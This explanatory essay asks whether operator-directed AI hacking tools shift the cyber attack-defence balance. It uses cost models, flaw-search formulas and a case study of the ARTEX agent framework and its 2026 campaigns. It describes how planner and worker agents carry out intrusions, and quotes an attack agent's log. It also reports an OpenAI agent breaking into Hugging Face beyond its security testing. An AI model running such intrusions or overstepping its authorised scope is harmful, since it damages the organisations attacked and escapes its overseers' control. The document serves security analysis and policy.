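# Do AI hacking tools that still need an operator shift the balance between cyber attack and defence?

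## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Computer security means protecting computers and the data on them from people who have no right to them. Attackers and defenders have long used many of the same tools, such as programs that search a network for weak points, and both now use AI. Since 2025 attackers have used language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to carry out large parts of break-ins that skilled people used to do by hand. Most of these systems still need an operator, a person who directs the tool and uses what it obtains. Others, so far mainly in laboratories, spread from machine to machine with nobody directing them.

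People disagree about whether AI hacking tools that still need an operator give attackers an edge. A common argument is that they change little, because defenders can use them too and have more money, more skilled people and the law on their side. Judging this argument requires knowing what a break-in consists of, who is on each side, and what "an edge" would mean.

### One ordinary intrusion

A company's attack surface is the set of points where an outsider could try to get in. For a plumbing-parts wholesaler with sixty employees, these could be its website, its email system, the gateway through which staff connect from home, and an accounting program that a supplier maintains remotely.

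An intrusion (unauthorised entry into a network and what the intruder does there) often starts with a scan, in which the attacker runs a program that contacts a great many internet addresses and records which software responds at each. At the wholesaler's address, the scan finds that the gateway runs an old version with a known vulnerability. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. In this example, the flaw lets a stranger skip the password check. The attacker still needs an exploit, which is a working method of using the flaw, but can often copy one if the flaw is well known.

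Three weeks earlier the gateway's maker released a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. A patch protects only the machines it is installed on, and nobody at the wholesaler has installed this one. Such delays are common. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Sometimes there is no patch to install, because attackers have found a flaw that the maker does not know about, called a zero-day.

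Exploits were the most common way in, at 32%, among the 2025 cases behind the *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, the Google unit that companies call in after a break-in. Attackers can also log in with stolen credentials, the user names and passwords of real employees, which requires no flaw in the software. Some attackers get these by telephone, for instance by posing as an employee who has lost a password. Calls of this general kind were the way in for 11% of the cases, compared with 6% for fraudulent email.

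Once through the gateway, the intruder controls one machine, and probably not an interesting one. The intruder next has to install a backdoor to return later, look around, find the password of someone with wider rights, and use it to log in to the next machine and the one after that, which is called lateral movement. This takes judgement because no two networks are alike, and Murphy and Stone argue that before advanced AI hardly any of these steps worked reliably without a skilled person. Intruders can also fail at this stage. In the break-ins that the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes phase by phase, security software blocked some attempts to reach the servers that control a network's accounts.

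One criminal group may break in and another carry out the extortion. Mandiant found that the median time between the first group's entry and the second group's access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's software as it enters. The second group copies the wholesaler's customer files and deletes the backups. It then runs ransomware, a program that encrypts a company's data so that nobody can read it without a key, and demands money.

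A spy would leave out the ransomware and the ransom demand, and try to stay undetected. The median intrusion in Mandiant's 2025 cases went unnoticed for 14 days, and the median espionage case for 122 days. Ransomware victims most often learned of the break-in from the attackers (44% of cases).

### Who attacks and who defends

Criminals want money, which they get by extortion, fraud or selling what they steal. Criminal groups made up 41% of the groups that Mandiant observed in 2025, and espionage groups 16%. State services, meaning intelligence agencies and military units, want secrets and sometimes want to disrupt or destroy. They have large teams and some of the most advanced methods. The two kinds of attacker overlap. Lohn (2025) notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that some gangs have a government's protection and that some state hackers moonlight as criminals.

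Amateurs break into computer systems out of curiosity or for entertainment, and lack of skill has mostly held them back. New AI tools may be changing that. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike says in ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026) that with these tools "you only need the intent to be successful". CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so his remark is better treated as a claim to test than as a finding.

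Among defenders, large firms can pay for teams that watch their networks day and night, though they also draw the most capable attackers. Small organisations such as the wholesaler cannot afford such teams. Many of them are what Murphy and Stone call trailing-edge organisations, which adopt security measures late, usually because they lack money or staff. Some have judged, often correctly until now, that no attacker would bother with them.

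Governments are targets, but they also issue warnings, set standards, arrest people and break into their rivals' networks. Software makers defend everyone who uses their products, because usually only they can write the patch. A flaw they miss exposes all their customers at once.

### What the balance compares

The attack-defence balance compares what attackers must spend to succeed with what defenders must spend to stop them. The idea comes from the study of war, where scholars call it the offense-defense balance. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's deployed forces. For computers, let A be what an attacker must spend to get into a given organisation and D what that organisation must spend to keep the attacker out. The balance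 is A/D, so attackers gain if A falls while D stays the same.

Nobody can simply look up A and D. Lohn notes that published estimates of the cost of an offensive operation differ by a factor of a million. He also doubts that settling on a single balance is feasible or even desirable. Writers have used the phrase to mean the likelihood of war, the extent of the damage, the power to coerce and the inconvenience of remembering thirty passwords. He thinks it is more useful to ask which way AI moves things from where they are now. That question is easier to answer because evidence about a change in one part of A or D is useful even when the totals are unknown.

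Three questions are easily confused here: whether the ratio of costs changes, whether total harm changes, and whether the answer is the same for every defender.

Harm can rise while the ratio stays the same, as an invented example shows. Suppose that breaking into the wholesaler takes $10,000 of skilled labour, keeping intruders out would cost $50,000, and an attack brings in $6,000 on average. A/D is 0.2, and a sensible criminal would not attack because it would lose money. If AI cuts both costs by 70%, A falls to $3,000 and D to $15,000, so the ratio is still 0.2. But an attack now makes an average profit of $3,000, so the wholesaler can expect one unless it spends the $15,000 on defence.

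The example assumes that attackers act when they expect to earn more than they spend. Murphy and Stone start from the same assumption and add that the limited supply of trained attackers and the fear of prison also hold attacks back. They think a shortage of skilled labour, not a shortage of vulnerable companies, has kept the number of attacks down.

Equal access to a tool also doesn't guarantee that the ratio stays the same. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) used simple models to study what happens as both sides invest more in a conflict. In their model of attacks through undiscovered software flaws, extra investment favoured the attacker when investment was low and the defender when it was high.

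Figures for total harm are easier to find than figures for the ratio, and people often quote them as if they measured both. The FBI's count of losses from internet crime passed $20 billion in a single year for the first time, with just over a million complaints, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. That total includes romance scams and other frauds in which nobody breaks into a computer, and it doesn't measure what the victims would have had to spend to be safe. Counts of attacks are also hard to interpret. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, points out that a rise may reflect AI assistance or only better detection.

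An average change in the balance can hide differences between defenders. Murphy and Stone observe that talk of a balance presumes a defender who responds. A large technology company does, so the exact balance matters a good deal to it. A company that spends almost nothing on defence loses to almost any attacker who takes an interest, whatever the balance is. In the British survey they cite, only 40% of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) and only 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. AI could therefore leave the balance level, or even tilt it towards defence, for firms that invest in security, while leaving those that spend almost nothing worse off.

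### Four grades of AI involvement

How much any of this changes depends on how much of the work the AI does, and on what it leaves to a person.

| Grade | What the AI does | What a person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Answers questions and writes pieces of code or text | The target, every step, and the use of the result |
| Directed hacking tool | Carries out much or most of an intrusion, and does not spread by itself | The target and the goal, often some approvals on the way, and the use of the result |
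| Agent that completes a whole intrusion alone | Carries out every step of the break-in, sometimes including the choice of victim | Usually whether to start it, with what general aim, and the use of the result |
| Self-propagating agent | Breaks into new machines, copies itself there and continues | At most, whether to release the first copy |

Most recorded misuse has been closer to the assistant's end. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of the account holders, 69% had used Claude to develop attack tools, chiefly malicious software, and only 6.5% had used it for lateral movement. The sample is limited to one company's models and to accounts with enough detail to analyse. Four in five had used Claude Code, which can run programs as well as write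 them, so the grade depends less on the product than on what a person lets it do.

A directed hacking tool runs inside an agent framework, software that lets one or more language models plan, run other programs and act on the results. Bengio and colleagues write that the attackers in an espionage campaign Anthropic reported in November 2025 had automated 80–90% of the effort and stepped in only at critical decision points. ARTEX, an open-source tool that appeared in July 2026, is also a directed tool, because its user names a target and a goal.

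When Bengio and colleagues published in February 2026, nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a real attack from end to end. That July, the security company Sysdig described a ransomware operation. According to The News International's *Researchers uncover first fully autonomous AI ransomware attack* (2026), a language model scouted the target, stole credentials, moved through the network and destroyed data with no person directing it.

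In the same month, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed a break-in by an AI agent. The agent turned out to be an OpenAI system that had got in during security testing, according to *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* (Moyo, 2026). There may have been no operator who wanted this break-in.

In November Google described what its analysts believe was the first attack with no person involved at any stage of the intrusion, although Sysdig had said much the same of its own case. Otto (2026) explains in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the system compared widely used software before and after each patch, inferred which flaw the patch had removed, drafted an exploit and ran it. People still had a role outside the intrusion, as the configuration file had a place for the user to enter the keys that give access to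 AI models.

A self-propagating agent also uses each machine it captures to reach others. It is an AI version of the computer worm, a program that copies itself across networks.

News reports rarely distinguish these grades. The word "autonomous" usually means a directed hacking tool or an agent that completes one intrusion alone, and seldom an agent that spreads. The FBI uses the word in the title of its ARTEX notice, then explains that a person sets the objective. TechSpot's *FBI says hackers are using an autonomous AI tool* (2026) repeats the word. The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight* applies it to the Google case, in which nobody took part between start and finish.

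The roboticist Mayoral-Vilches (2025), who objects to such usage in *Cybersecurity AI*, is stricter than either. His scale has six levels, from no tools to full autonomy, and a system can't reach the top level if a person can veto its choice at any point. His example is XBOW, a tool for finding flaws that its makers called "fully autonomous" although their staff had reviewed its findings before submitting them. The scale counts the tasks that software can do unaided: planning, scanning, exploiting and repairing. It doesn't count copying itself to another machine, so a system could reach the top level without being able to spread.

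## The argument that the balance would hold, and a model of equal access

The argument that the balance would hold is about directed hacking tools. In steps, it runs:

1. Attackers and defenders can both use the tool.
2. Each attack still needs an operator.
3. Defenders have more money than attackers.
4. Defenders have more skilled people.
5. The law favours defenders.
6. So the relative strength of the two sides stays about where it is.

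Steps 1 to 5 are premises and step 6 is the conclusion. Someone could doubt any of the premises, but the conclusion still would not follow if all five were true. It needs a further assumption, which fails even in simple models of the problem.

### Published versions of the argument

In an interview with Google Cloud, the security expert Bruce Schneier defends the equal-access part of the argument. He says attackers now use AI to find flaws and build exploits, but defenders have powerful automation too. He expects an arms race lasting several years, rather than little change.

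The fullest case for stability is Tabarrok's (2023) historical argument in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*. He points out that although computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, no country has gained a decisive advantage, and viruses and ransomware, though common, do not endanger a large share of the internet economy. He finds the same stability in war, where deaths per head show almost no long-run trend from 1400 to 2013, although soldiers went from swords to airstrikes. His explanation, which he calls underdeveloped, is that every attacker is also a defender. Invaders must hold what they conquer and hackers must protect their own computers, so a technology that makes attack easier gives no party a clear gain.

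In the replies to Tabarrok's post, Ben Stewart objected that deaths in war depend on much besides technology, and that castles, cannons, machine guns and tanks are standard examples of inventions that shifted the advantage. Another reader doubted that outsiders can judge the balance in computer security at all, because so little about offensive operations is public.

Another problem with the evidence from computer security is that it measures total harm, which can stay level because defenders spend more every year. Tabarrok reports that the American military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, faster than the economy. He reads this as normal growth, since more of the economy had moved online. But spending would also have grown if the balance had slowly shifted against defenders and they had paid to make up the difference.

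His explanation also doesn't fit every attacker. Wei Dai replied that a person who wants to destroy the world with an engineered virus has nothing to defend. Ransomware gangs do have servers and money to protect, and Lohn notes that state services often break into attackers' machines. But a gang has much less to lose from insecure computers than the hospitals and companies it attacks.

The forum essay *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* describes a different mechanism. Suppose $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier. The carrier's owner would then buy any protection that cost less than the carrier, so it would lose less than the $10 billion at risk. The more value a new weapon threatens, the more its potential victims can afford to spend on stopping it. This is a good reason to expect defenders to limit the damage, but a weaker reason to expect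 the balance to hold, because the owner now has to pay for protection that nobody needed before. Reaching an equilibrium also takes time, and one of Tabarrok's readers asked how long it would take and what would happen in the meantime.

Together, these points make a better argument than the six steps alone. A directed hacking tool makes skilled people more productive on both sides. Attackers need operators to use it, and operators are scarce and can go to prison. Defenders can run the same tool against their own systems openly, as often as they can afford, and if attacks increase they have both the motive and the money to run it more. Computing became much cheaper over decades without causing the upheaval that people predicted, so anyone who expects this tool to be different should have to show why.

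Writers who accept that attackers and defenders have equal access to AI tools disagree about how this affects the balance. In *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, Maschmeyer (2026) argues that it favours defence. He says attackers depend on deception and defenders on detection, and that language models are good at detecting patterns but poor at inventing ways to deceive. The advantage should be greatest for large organisations, which have the most data to train detection systems.

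He attaches three conditions: both sides must adopt AI, organisations must install patches faster, and the kind of model must not fundamentally change. He makes an exception for small organisations that cannot afford good defences, which he expects to become more vulnerable. He therefore rejects the conclusion that the balance stays the same, for strong defenders as well as weak ones.

His claim about deception is the most vulnerable to new evidence. He wrote in April 2026, and in November of that year Google described an attack involving a system that drafted its own exploits. However, the system worked from published patches, which requires less inventiveness than finding an unknown flaw.

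*Tipping the Scales* (2025), by the American security think tank CNAS, also starts from the premise that AI will help both sides. It concludes that AI may help attackers more, so the premise evidently does not settle whether the balance would hold.

### The missing assumption

The premises about money, skill and law describe advantages that defenders already have. A company's security budget and a criminal's fear of arrest, for example, already affect the balance between attack and defence. These advantages cannot show that the balance will stay the same unless the tool leaves their effect unchanged. If a tool did the work of ten skilled people for a small fee, having more skilled people would be less of an advantage.

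Lawfare's *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* describes an advantage for attackers across the whole internet that has lasted for decades. If that is right, defenders would still be behind even if AI hacking tools left the balance unchanged.

The need for an operator limits the number of attacks only if one operator can run about as many as before. *Offense at Scale*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, says most defences were built on the assumption of "attacker scarcity". A tool can remove much of that scarcity while still needing an operator for every attack.

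The argument therefore rests mostly on equal access. The reasoning seems to be that if a tool makes both sides ten times as productive, the gains cancel. That holds only if the outcome depends on the ratio of the two efforts and not on their size. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same assumption in an older definition of the balance from the study of war. On that definition, if $3 million of attacking forces can just overcome $1 million of defending forces, then $6 million must just overcome $2 million. This often isn't true. For example, a wall along half a border is nearly useless because the enemy can walk round it, so doubling its length to cover the whole border much more than doubles its value.

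### What happens when both sides search harder

The forum essay *The Dual-Use Gap* argues that equal gains do not cancel out, because if AI makes attackers and defenders each n times better, mistakes matter more and weak systems suffer more. It gives little explanation of why this would happen, but Garfinkel and Dafoe had already described a mechanism in their model of the search for zero-days.

In the model, a system contains N flaws. The attacker spends effort A on looking for them and the defender spends effort D, measured so that one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. Whenever the defender finds a flaw, it stops being useful to the attacker. The number of zero-days the attacker can expect is then

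S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds. The rest is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed.

Even when attacker and defender spend the same amount, the number of zero-days the attacker can expect depends on how much each spends. In a system with ten flaws, that number is 0.9 if each side spends one unit, 2.5 if each spends five, and zero if each spends ten.

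The ratio of the attacker's spending to the defender's moves in the same way. To expect one zero-day, the attacker must spend about 1.1 units against a defender who spends 1, but only 2 against a defender who spends 5, so the ratio falls from 1.1 to 0.4. Against a defender who spends 9, the attacker needs 10, and the ratio is back at 1.1. Once the defender spends more than 9, the attacker can't expect a zero-day however much it spends.

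Two people who each search a little will mostly find different flaws. At first, then, the defender has missed nearly everything the attacker finds, and more searching by both sides produces more zero-days. But the number of flaws is finite, so once the defender has found most of them, few remain that only the attacker knows about.

The later shift towards defence happens only if the defender can eventually cover every point of attack and a covered point is safe. Garfinkel and Dafoe give missiles fired at a ship as a case where this does not hold. Interceptors sometimes miss, and the defender probably cannot fill the sky with them, so if the attacker fires twice as many missiles and the defender twice as many interceptors, the expected number of hits also doubles. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the shift could happen for software if tools let defenders find a large majority of the flaws in their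 software faster than programmers add new ones. They expect the short-run effect of automation to be ambiguous.

How long the short run lasts depends on how much there is to search. Marcel D, a commenter on Tabarrok's post, described a simple simulation in reply to a reader who doubted that equal speed-ups could favour attack. An attacker and a defender search a grid where a few squares contain flaws. If the grid is a single square, multiplying both budgets changes nothing, because both sides find whatever is there and only the order matters. If the grid is endless, multiplying both budgets helps only the attacker, because the defender will almost never search the same squares. Marcel D warned that the simulation rested on unrealistic assumptions and might contain bugs. But the reasoning about the two extremes does not depend on the simulation, and it is consistent with Garfinkel and Dafoe's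 formula.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Unlike Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, the following model includes the possibility that a defender finds a flaw but never installs the fix. All the numbers are invented to illustrate a pattern and do not estimate anyone's actual risk.

A system has n flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in. A tool multiplies the searching effort of both sides by k, so k = 1 is the world without the tool. Three more numbers are needed:

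- α, which measures how readily the attacker finds flaws
- δ, which measures how readily the defender finds them
- u, the share of fixes that nobody ever installs

The attacker finds a particular flaw with probability 1 − e^(−αk). This rises quickly at first and then levels off, because someone who has already found most of the flaws keeps finding the same ones again. The defender misses the flaw with probability e^(−δk). A flaw stays usable if the defender misses it, or if the defender finds it but nobody installs the fix. The probability of one or the other is e^(−δk) + u(1 − e^(−δk)), which is the same as u + (1 − u)e^(−δk). So the chance that a given flaw is open to the attacker is

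q = (1 − e^(−αk)) × (u + (1 − u)e^(−δk))

and the chance that the attacker has at least one way in is 1 − (1 − q)^n.

Let n = 100, α = 0.01 and δ = 0.03. The defender then initially finds flaws about three times as readily as the attacker, which is one way to grant the premises about money and skill.

| Multiplier k | Open flaws on average, all fixes installed | Chance of a way in, all fixes installed | Open flaws on average, 5% of fixes never installed | Chance of a way in, 5% of fixes never installed |
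|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 62% | 1.0 | 62% |
| 10 | 7.0 | 99.9% | 7.2 | 99.9% |
| 30 | 10.5 | almost 100% | 11.3 | almost 100% |
| 100 | 3.1 | 96% | 6.2 | 99.8% |
| 200 | 0.2 | 19% | 4.5 | 99% |

Both sides have the same tool in every row, and it multiplies their efforts equally. Yet with all fixes installed, the chance that an attacker has a way in rises from 62% to near certainty and then falls to 19% as the tool becomes more powerful. Equal access does not by itself preserve the balance, and it can favour either side.

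The number of open flaws peaks at k = (1/α) × ln(1 + α/δ), which is about 29 here. The defender's existing advantage affects when the peak comes and how high it is. If the defender found flaws ten times as readily as the attacker (δ = 0.1), the chance of a way in would start at 60%, peak at 97% when k is about 10, and fall to 23% by k = 50. In the model, then, money and skill help mainly by making the peak come sooner, but they don't prevent the rise before it.

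A larger system has the opposite effect. Suppose there are 10,000 flaws instead of 100, and each side's effort is spread a hundred times more thinly, so that α = 0.0001 and δ = 0.0003. The attacker starts with almost the same chance as before, 63%. But that chance now peaks near k = 2,900, and at k = 200 the attacker is practically certain to have a way in, which illustrates Marcel D's point.

The last two columns of the table show a defender who benefits from every discovery but leaves one fix in twenty uninstalled. The missing fixes hardly matter when k is small, but at k = 200 they raise the chance from 19% to 99%. A more powerful tool doesn't help, because the chance approaches 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%, as k grows without limit. To bring that limit below one half, the defender would have to leave fewer than about seven fixes in a thousand uninstalled. A company that is slow to install updates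 therefore gains much less from a better flaw-finding tool than the tool's performance suggests.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats every flaw as a complete way in. Some are, such as a website flaw that lets anyone see other users' records. But an intruder who gets through a company's gateway usually has to pass further defences, and *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) shows how much those defences can matter.

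He considers a target behind m layers of defence, each of which fails with probability p. One attempt gets through all of them with probability p^m, and the chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p^m)^N. With ten layers that each fail 43% of the time, five attempts have a combined chance of about one in a thousand. With each added layer, an attacker needs 1/0.43, or about 2.3, times as many attempts to have the same chance. Seventeen more layers would offset a million-fold increase in attempts. If each added layer failed only one time in ten, six more would be enough.

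This is the best theoretical reason to think that defenders can withstand a flood of AI attacks, but it depends on the layers failing independently. If one stolen password opens five layers, they protect no better than one. Lohn also acknowledges that each defence may slow down work, annoy users or cost money. A bank might manage seventeen extra layers, but the plumbing-parts wholesaler probably couldn't.

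The same paper also models layers of defence that only delay an intruder, who succeeds if the last layer gives way before the defender notices. If the tool makes both sides twice as fast, the chance that any single attack succeeds is unchanged. But each attacker can now make twice as many attempts in a month, so the chance that at least one succeeds goes up. Equal gains in speed therefore do not cancel out unless the defender adds layers. In Lohn's example, where detection is about as fast as the attacker's progress, roughly three more layers would offset a tenfold speed-up on both sides.

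Speeding up only some of the defender's work would be worse. A reader of Tabarrok's post with the user name finm raised the possibility of fixed delays. If a person must approve every patch and people do not get faster, a delay that may have been harmless when attackers took months could be ruinous when they take hours. The invented model cannot represent this because it includes only which flaws each side has found, not which side found them first.

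The model also assumes that the system doesn't change, but programmers keep adding flaws, and Murphy and Stone point out that even repairs can introduce new ones. On the other hand, it assumes that the two sides search independently, which may be too pessimistic if both use the same tool, because two copies of one AI model might find the same flaws in the same order. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the more the two sides' discoveries overlap, the better for the defender, because a flaw that both find is no longer a zero-day once the defender has fixed it. It would be worth measuring how much different AI systems' discoveries overlap in practice.

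Finally, the model covers only software flaws, with one attacker and one target. It leaves out stolen passwords and employees who can be deceived over the telephone. It also gives both sides the same k, though in practice one side may adopt the tool first. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts that attackers will adopt it first and have a window of opportunity while bureaucracy delays defenders, but that defence will have the advantage in the long run.

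### Eighteen arguments and forty-four effects

Searching for flaws is only one part of the contest between attackers and defenders. In a 2025 review, Lohn tried to cover the rest. He searched the computer security literature for reasons to think one side has an advantage, consulted some of its leading authors, and found nine arguments for each side. He then asked how AI would strengthen or weaken each argument, at levels of ability ranging from the unreliable assistants of the time to systems better than any human expert. He did the same with forty-eight propositions about cyber conflict that three other scholars had collected.

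Two of Lohn's nine arguments for defence resemble premises of the argument that the balance would hold. One is that defenders outnumber attackers and have larger budgets. The other is that attackers generally act outside the law, which Lohn thinks AI is unlikely to change directly. But his list for defence also includes advantages that the argument's six steps omit, such as that defenders can design their own networks and watch everything that happens on them. His list for attack includes that attackers can choose their victim and timing, and that one success is often enough.

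That last advantage shows how hard it can be to tell whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Lohn imagines a strong defensive AI that can foresee and block a million methods of attack, against a weak offensive AI that can find only a thousand. If both draw their methods at random from a very large pool, at least one of the thousand may well be missing from the million, and the weaker system gets in. But if the stronger system finds every method the weaker one does, the attack fails. Which side benefits depends on how much the two sets of methods overlap, as in the models of flaw-finding.

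Another example is computing power, which should let defenders use more capable models than attackers during an intrusion. A defender can run a large AI model on its own machines and have it examine as much data as needed, but an attacker inside the same network must either use the victim's machines or send data out, and both risk detection. Defenders don't have this advantage against an attacker who looks for flaws in publicly available software on their own computers.

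A third example is expertise. Lohn thinks widely available expert-level AI could let small organisations secure their systems as well as large companies do. Small organisations might even become harder to break into than large companies, because they have fewer systems to protect. But attackers would have access to the same expertise, and the usual view in the field is that the best attackers eventually get into any target. Whether that would still be true depends on how many flaws and methods are left to find.

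Lohn compiled forty-four expected effects of AI from such assessments, in five groups: changes to the digital world that both sides work in, efforts to strengthen systems before an attack, the tactics of an attack in progress, the incentives and opportunities of attackers, and the consequences for conflict between states. Many of the effects work in opposite directions. For instance, AI will produce more code to protect, but it will also help people find and rewrite insecure code. For seven of the forty-four, it is unsettled which side will benefit. AI may, for example, write code that is "more or less secure".

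Lohn concludes that there is no single answer, because attackers and defenders have too many different goals and AI affects too many parts of the contest in opposing ways. Counting the effects on each side would not settle the question, since he gives them no weights and one large effect could outweigh ten small ones. His assessments are judgements rather than measurements, and he describes them as preliminary and uncertain. The Belfer Center at Harvard has published a similar warning about the field in general, that a balance makes sense only for specific operations, with specific goals, between specific adversaries.

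In its summary of the review, CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where Lohn works, gives conditions under which defenders would gain more than attackers. AI would have to reliably perform the security tasks that now overwhelm people, and defenders would have to keep up with the faster discovery of flaws and methods of attack. They could then make full use of their ability to slow intruders down. CSET calls this outcome "far from guaranteed".

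## How a directed hacking tool works and what its operator still does

The models of equal access treat an AI tool as a multiplier on each side's effort. For an attacker, the size of the multiplier depends on how much of an intrusion the tool carries out and how much still has to wait for a person. The most evidence on this comes from ARTEX, which many unrelated groups have used since the summer of 2026. Some left their records on servers that researchers could read.

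### From a typed goal to an intrusion

An agent framework such as ARTEX connects a language model to programs that scan networks or try to log in, and feeds the results back to the model. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike, interviewed by ABC News, calls the framework a harness and compares it to a car's chassis and wheels, with the model as the engine. ARTEX does not include a model. According to the FBI, its user connects it to one from an outside provider, such as Claude, OpenAI's GPT or the Chinese model DeepSeek.

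Frameworks with several agents generally divide the work between a planner and a set of workers. The planner is a language model instructed to break the user's goal into tasks. Each worker is another copy of a model, with one task and the programs it needs. The planner and workers share a record of what the workers have found so far, including what didn't work.

Suppose an operator aims such a tool at the plumbing-parts wholesaler and types in the goal of obtaining the customer files. The planner might first assign one worker to list the machines that can be reached from the internet and another to look for staff passwords in earlier leaks. The first worker reports that the gateway runs an old version with a known flaw. The planner reads this in the record and assigns a worker to try the flaw. If the attempt fails, the worker records the result, and the planner may assign a variation or turn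 to the accounting program that the supplier maintains. If it succeeds, the planner adds tasks inside the network, such as locating the files. This continues until the planner marks the goal as reached or the operator stops it.

The workers need the record to combine these short tasks into an intrusion, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and each new worker starts with no memory of what the others did. The record lets one worker open a database with a password that another found on a mail server hours earlier.

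Published evidence about ARTEX fits this general design. The FBI describes specialised agents that carry out a goal stated in ordinary language. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts from one group's ARTEX server. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens (word fragments) in a single intrusion, or roughly a billion English words. Most of this was presumably the same history, which a planner has to reread before each new decision.

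ARTEX also numbers its tasks. McCarthy and Ramati, of the cloud security company Wiz, found these numbers in the names of things the tool had created on victims' systems (*Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, 2026). In one campaign, the numbering continued from one victim to the next, which helped to show that the same operator had attacked more than a dozen organisations.

Automated attack programs existed long before language models, but most of them follow a fixed sequence and stop when a step fails. The new tools can change their approach. *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (UT Austin RSOC, 2026) quotes a session log in which an agent had found three installations of a program called Langflow and could not get into any of them. The agent wrote: "Deployments small (84 alive), exploitable probably 0. Search for larger-scale vulns." Without instruction from a person, it then compared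 the number of installations for ten product families and searched for recently published exploits.

ARTEX can also pursue several routes at once. In one case that McCarthy and Ramati describe, agents used stolen credentials to enter a company's code repository and moved from there into its cloud accounts. Meanwhile, other activity by the same operator started from a different stolen credential and ended with full control of a group of the company's servers. A human intruder would usually have followed one route and kept the other in reserve.

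This persistence changes which systems are worth attacking. The FBI says ARTEX is especially good at breaking into systems that get less attention than a company's main products, such as supplier portals, sales-support programs and old services still running. An agent is cheap enough to use on hundreds of these systems, even though each will probably yield nothing useful, while a skilled person's time is too expensive.

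The same design works for defenders, who can use it for penetration testing, which means breaking into a system at its owner's request to find its weak points. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) built a multi-agent framework with the confusingly similar name ARTEMIS. They evaluated it alongside ten security professionals on a live university network of about 8,000 machines, with permission.

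### Release, withdrawal and copies

A developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub. The FBI dates the release to July 2026, but Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, gives August. The FBI also says the project gained 1,500 to 2,000 stars (user bookmarks) within ten weeks. If those weeks ended when the developer withdrew the tool on 8 October, they began on 30 July, so a release at the end of July would explain both dates.

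By then attackers had used ARTEX against South Korean banks. In a statement on 8 October, the developer said that ARTEX was meant for learning, research and authorised testing, denied responsibility for crimes, and announced that the project would become closed source, with no more public versions. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) quotes a machine translation of the statement.

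The withdrawal had little effect because anyone who had already downloaded the code could keep it, change it and publish it again. The FBI lists modified copies, translated versions, archived copies and a paid edition called ARTEX PRO. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* reports that one modified copy, AntiFox, had already been used in attacks on Amazon cloud accounts by 12 November. Such copies can also put their users at risk. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that one contained a backdoor.

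Sources give very different impressions of how far the tool has spread, mostly because they count different things. McCarthy and Ramati mention hundreds of forks, which are copies that other programmers have made on GitHub to modify. TechRadar's headline, *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*, refers to more than 1,400 ARTEX consoles that anyone could find on the internet. These consoles are the web pages from which an operator controls the tool. The FBI puts the number of consoles at over 1,600. Both figures come from the security company Censys, so the counts were probably made on different dates.

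Neither figure is a count of attackers. ARTEX exposed its console to the internet unless the user changed the settings, so the search missed users who had changed them, and the FBI thinks the true number of installations is much higher. But some of the consoles must belong to legitimate testers, students and curious people. TechRadar reports that at least a tenth were in use alongside other malicious tools. That would mean at least 140 installations have a fairly clear link to attacks, while the purpose of well over a thousand is unknown.

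### What the campaigns achieved

The first ARTEX attacks to attract wide attention were carried out for money. The FBI says attackers took personal information about some 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Bot Mutiny, citing the news site BleepingComputer, adds that the attacker spoke Chinese and used Claude agents as well as ARTEX. The attacker left records of the Claude sessions in folders that anyone could open.

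The ConnectWise case involved more organisations. ConnectWise makes software for managing other companies' computers. Its Cloud Backup service copies customers' data from Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace, so customers have to give it standing access to their accounts. Attackers stole Cloud Backup credentials and used that access to enter the accounts. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the attack to a group it calls Storm-0940 and considers aligned with the Chinese state.

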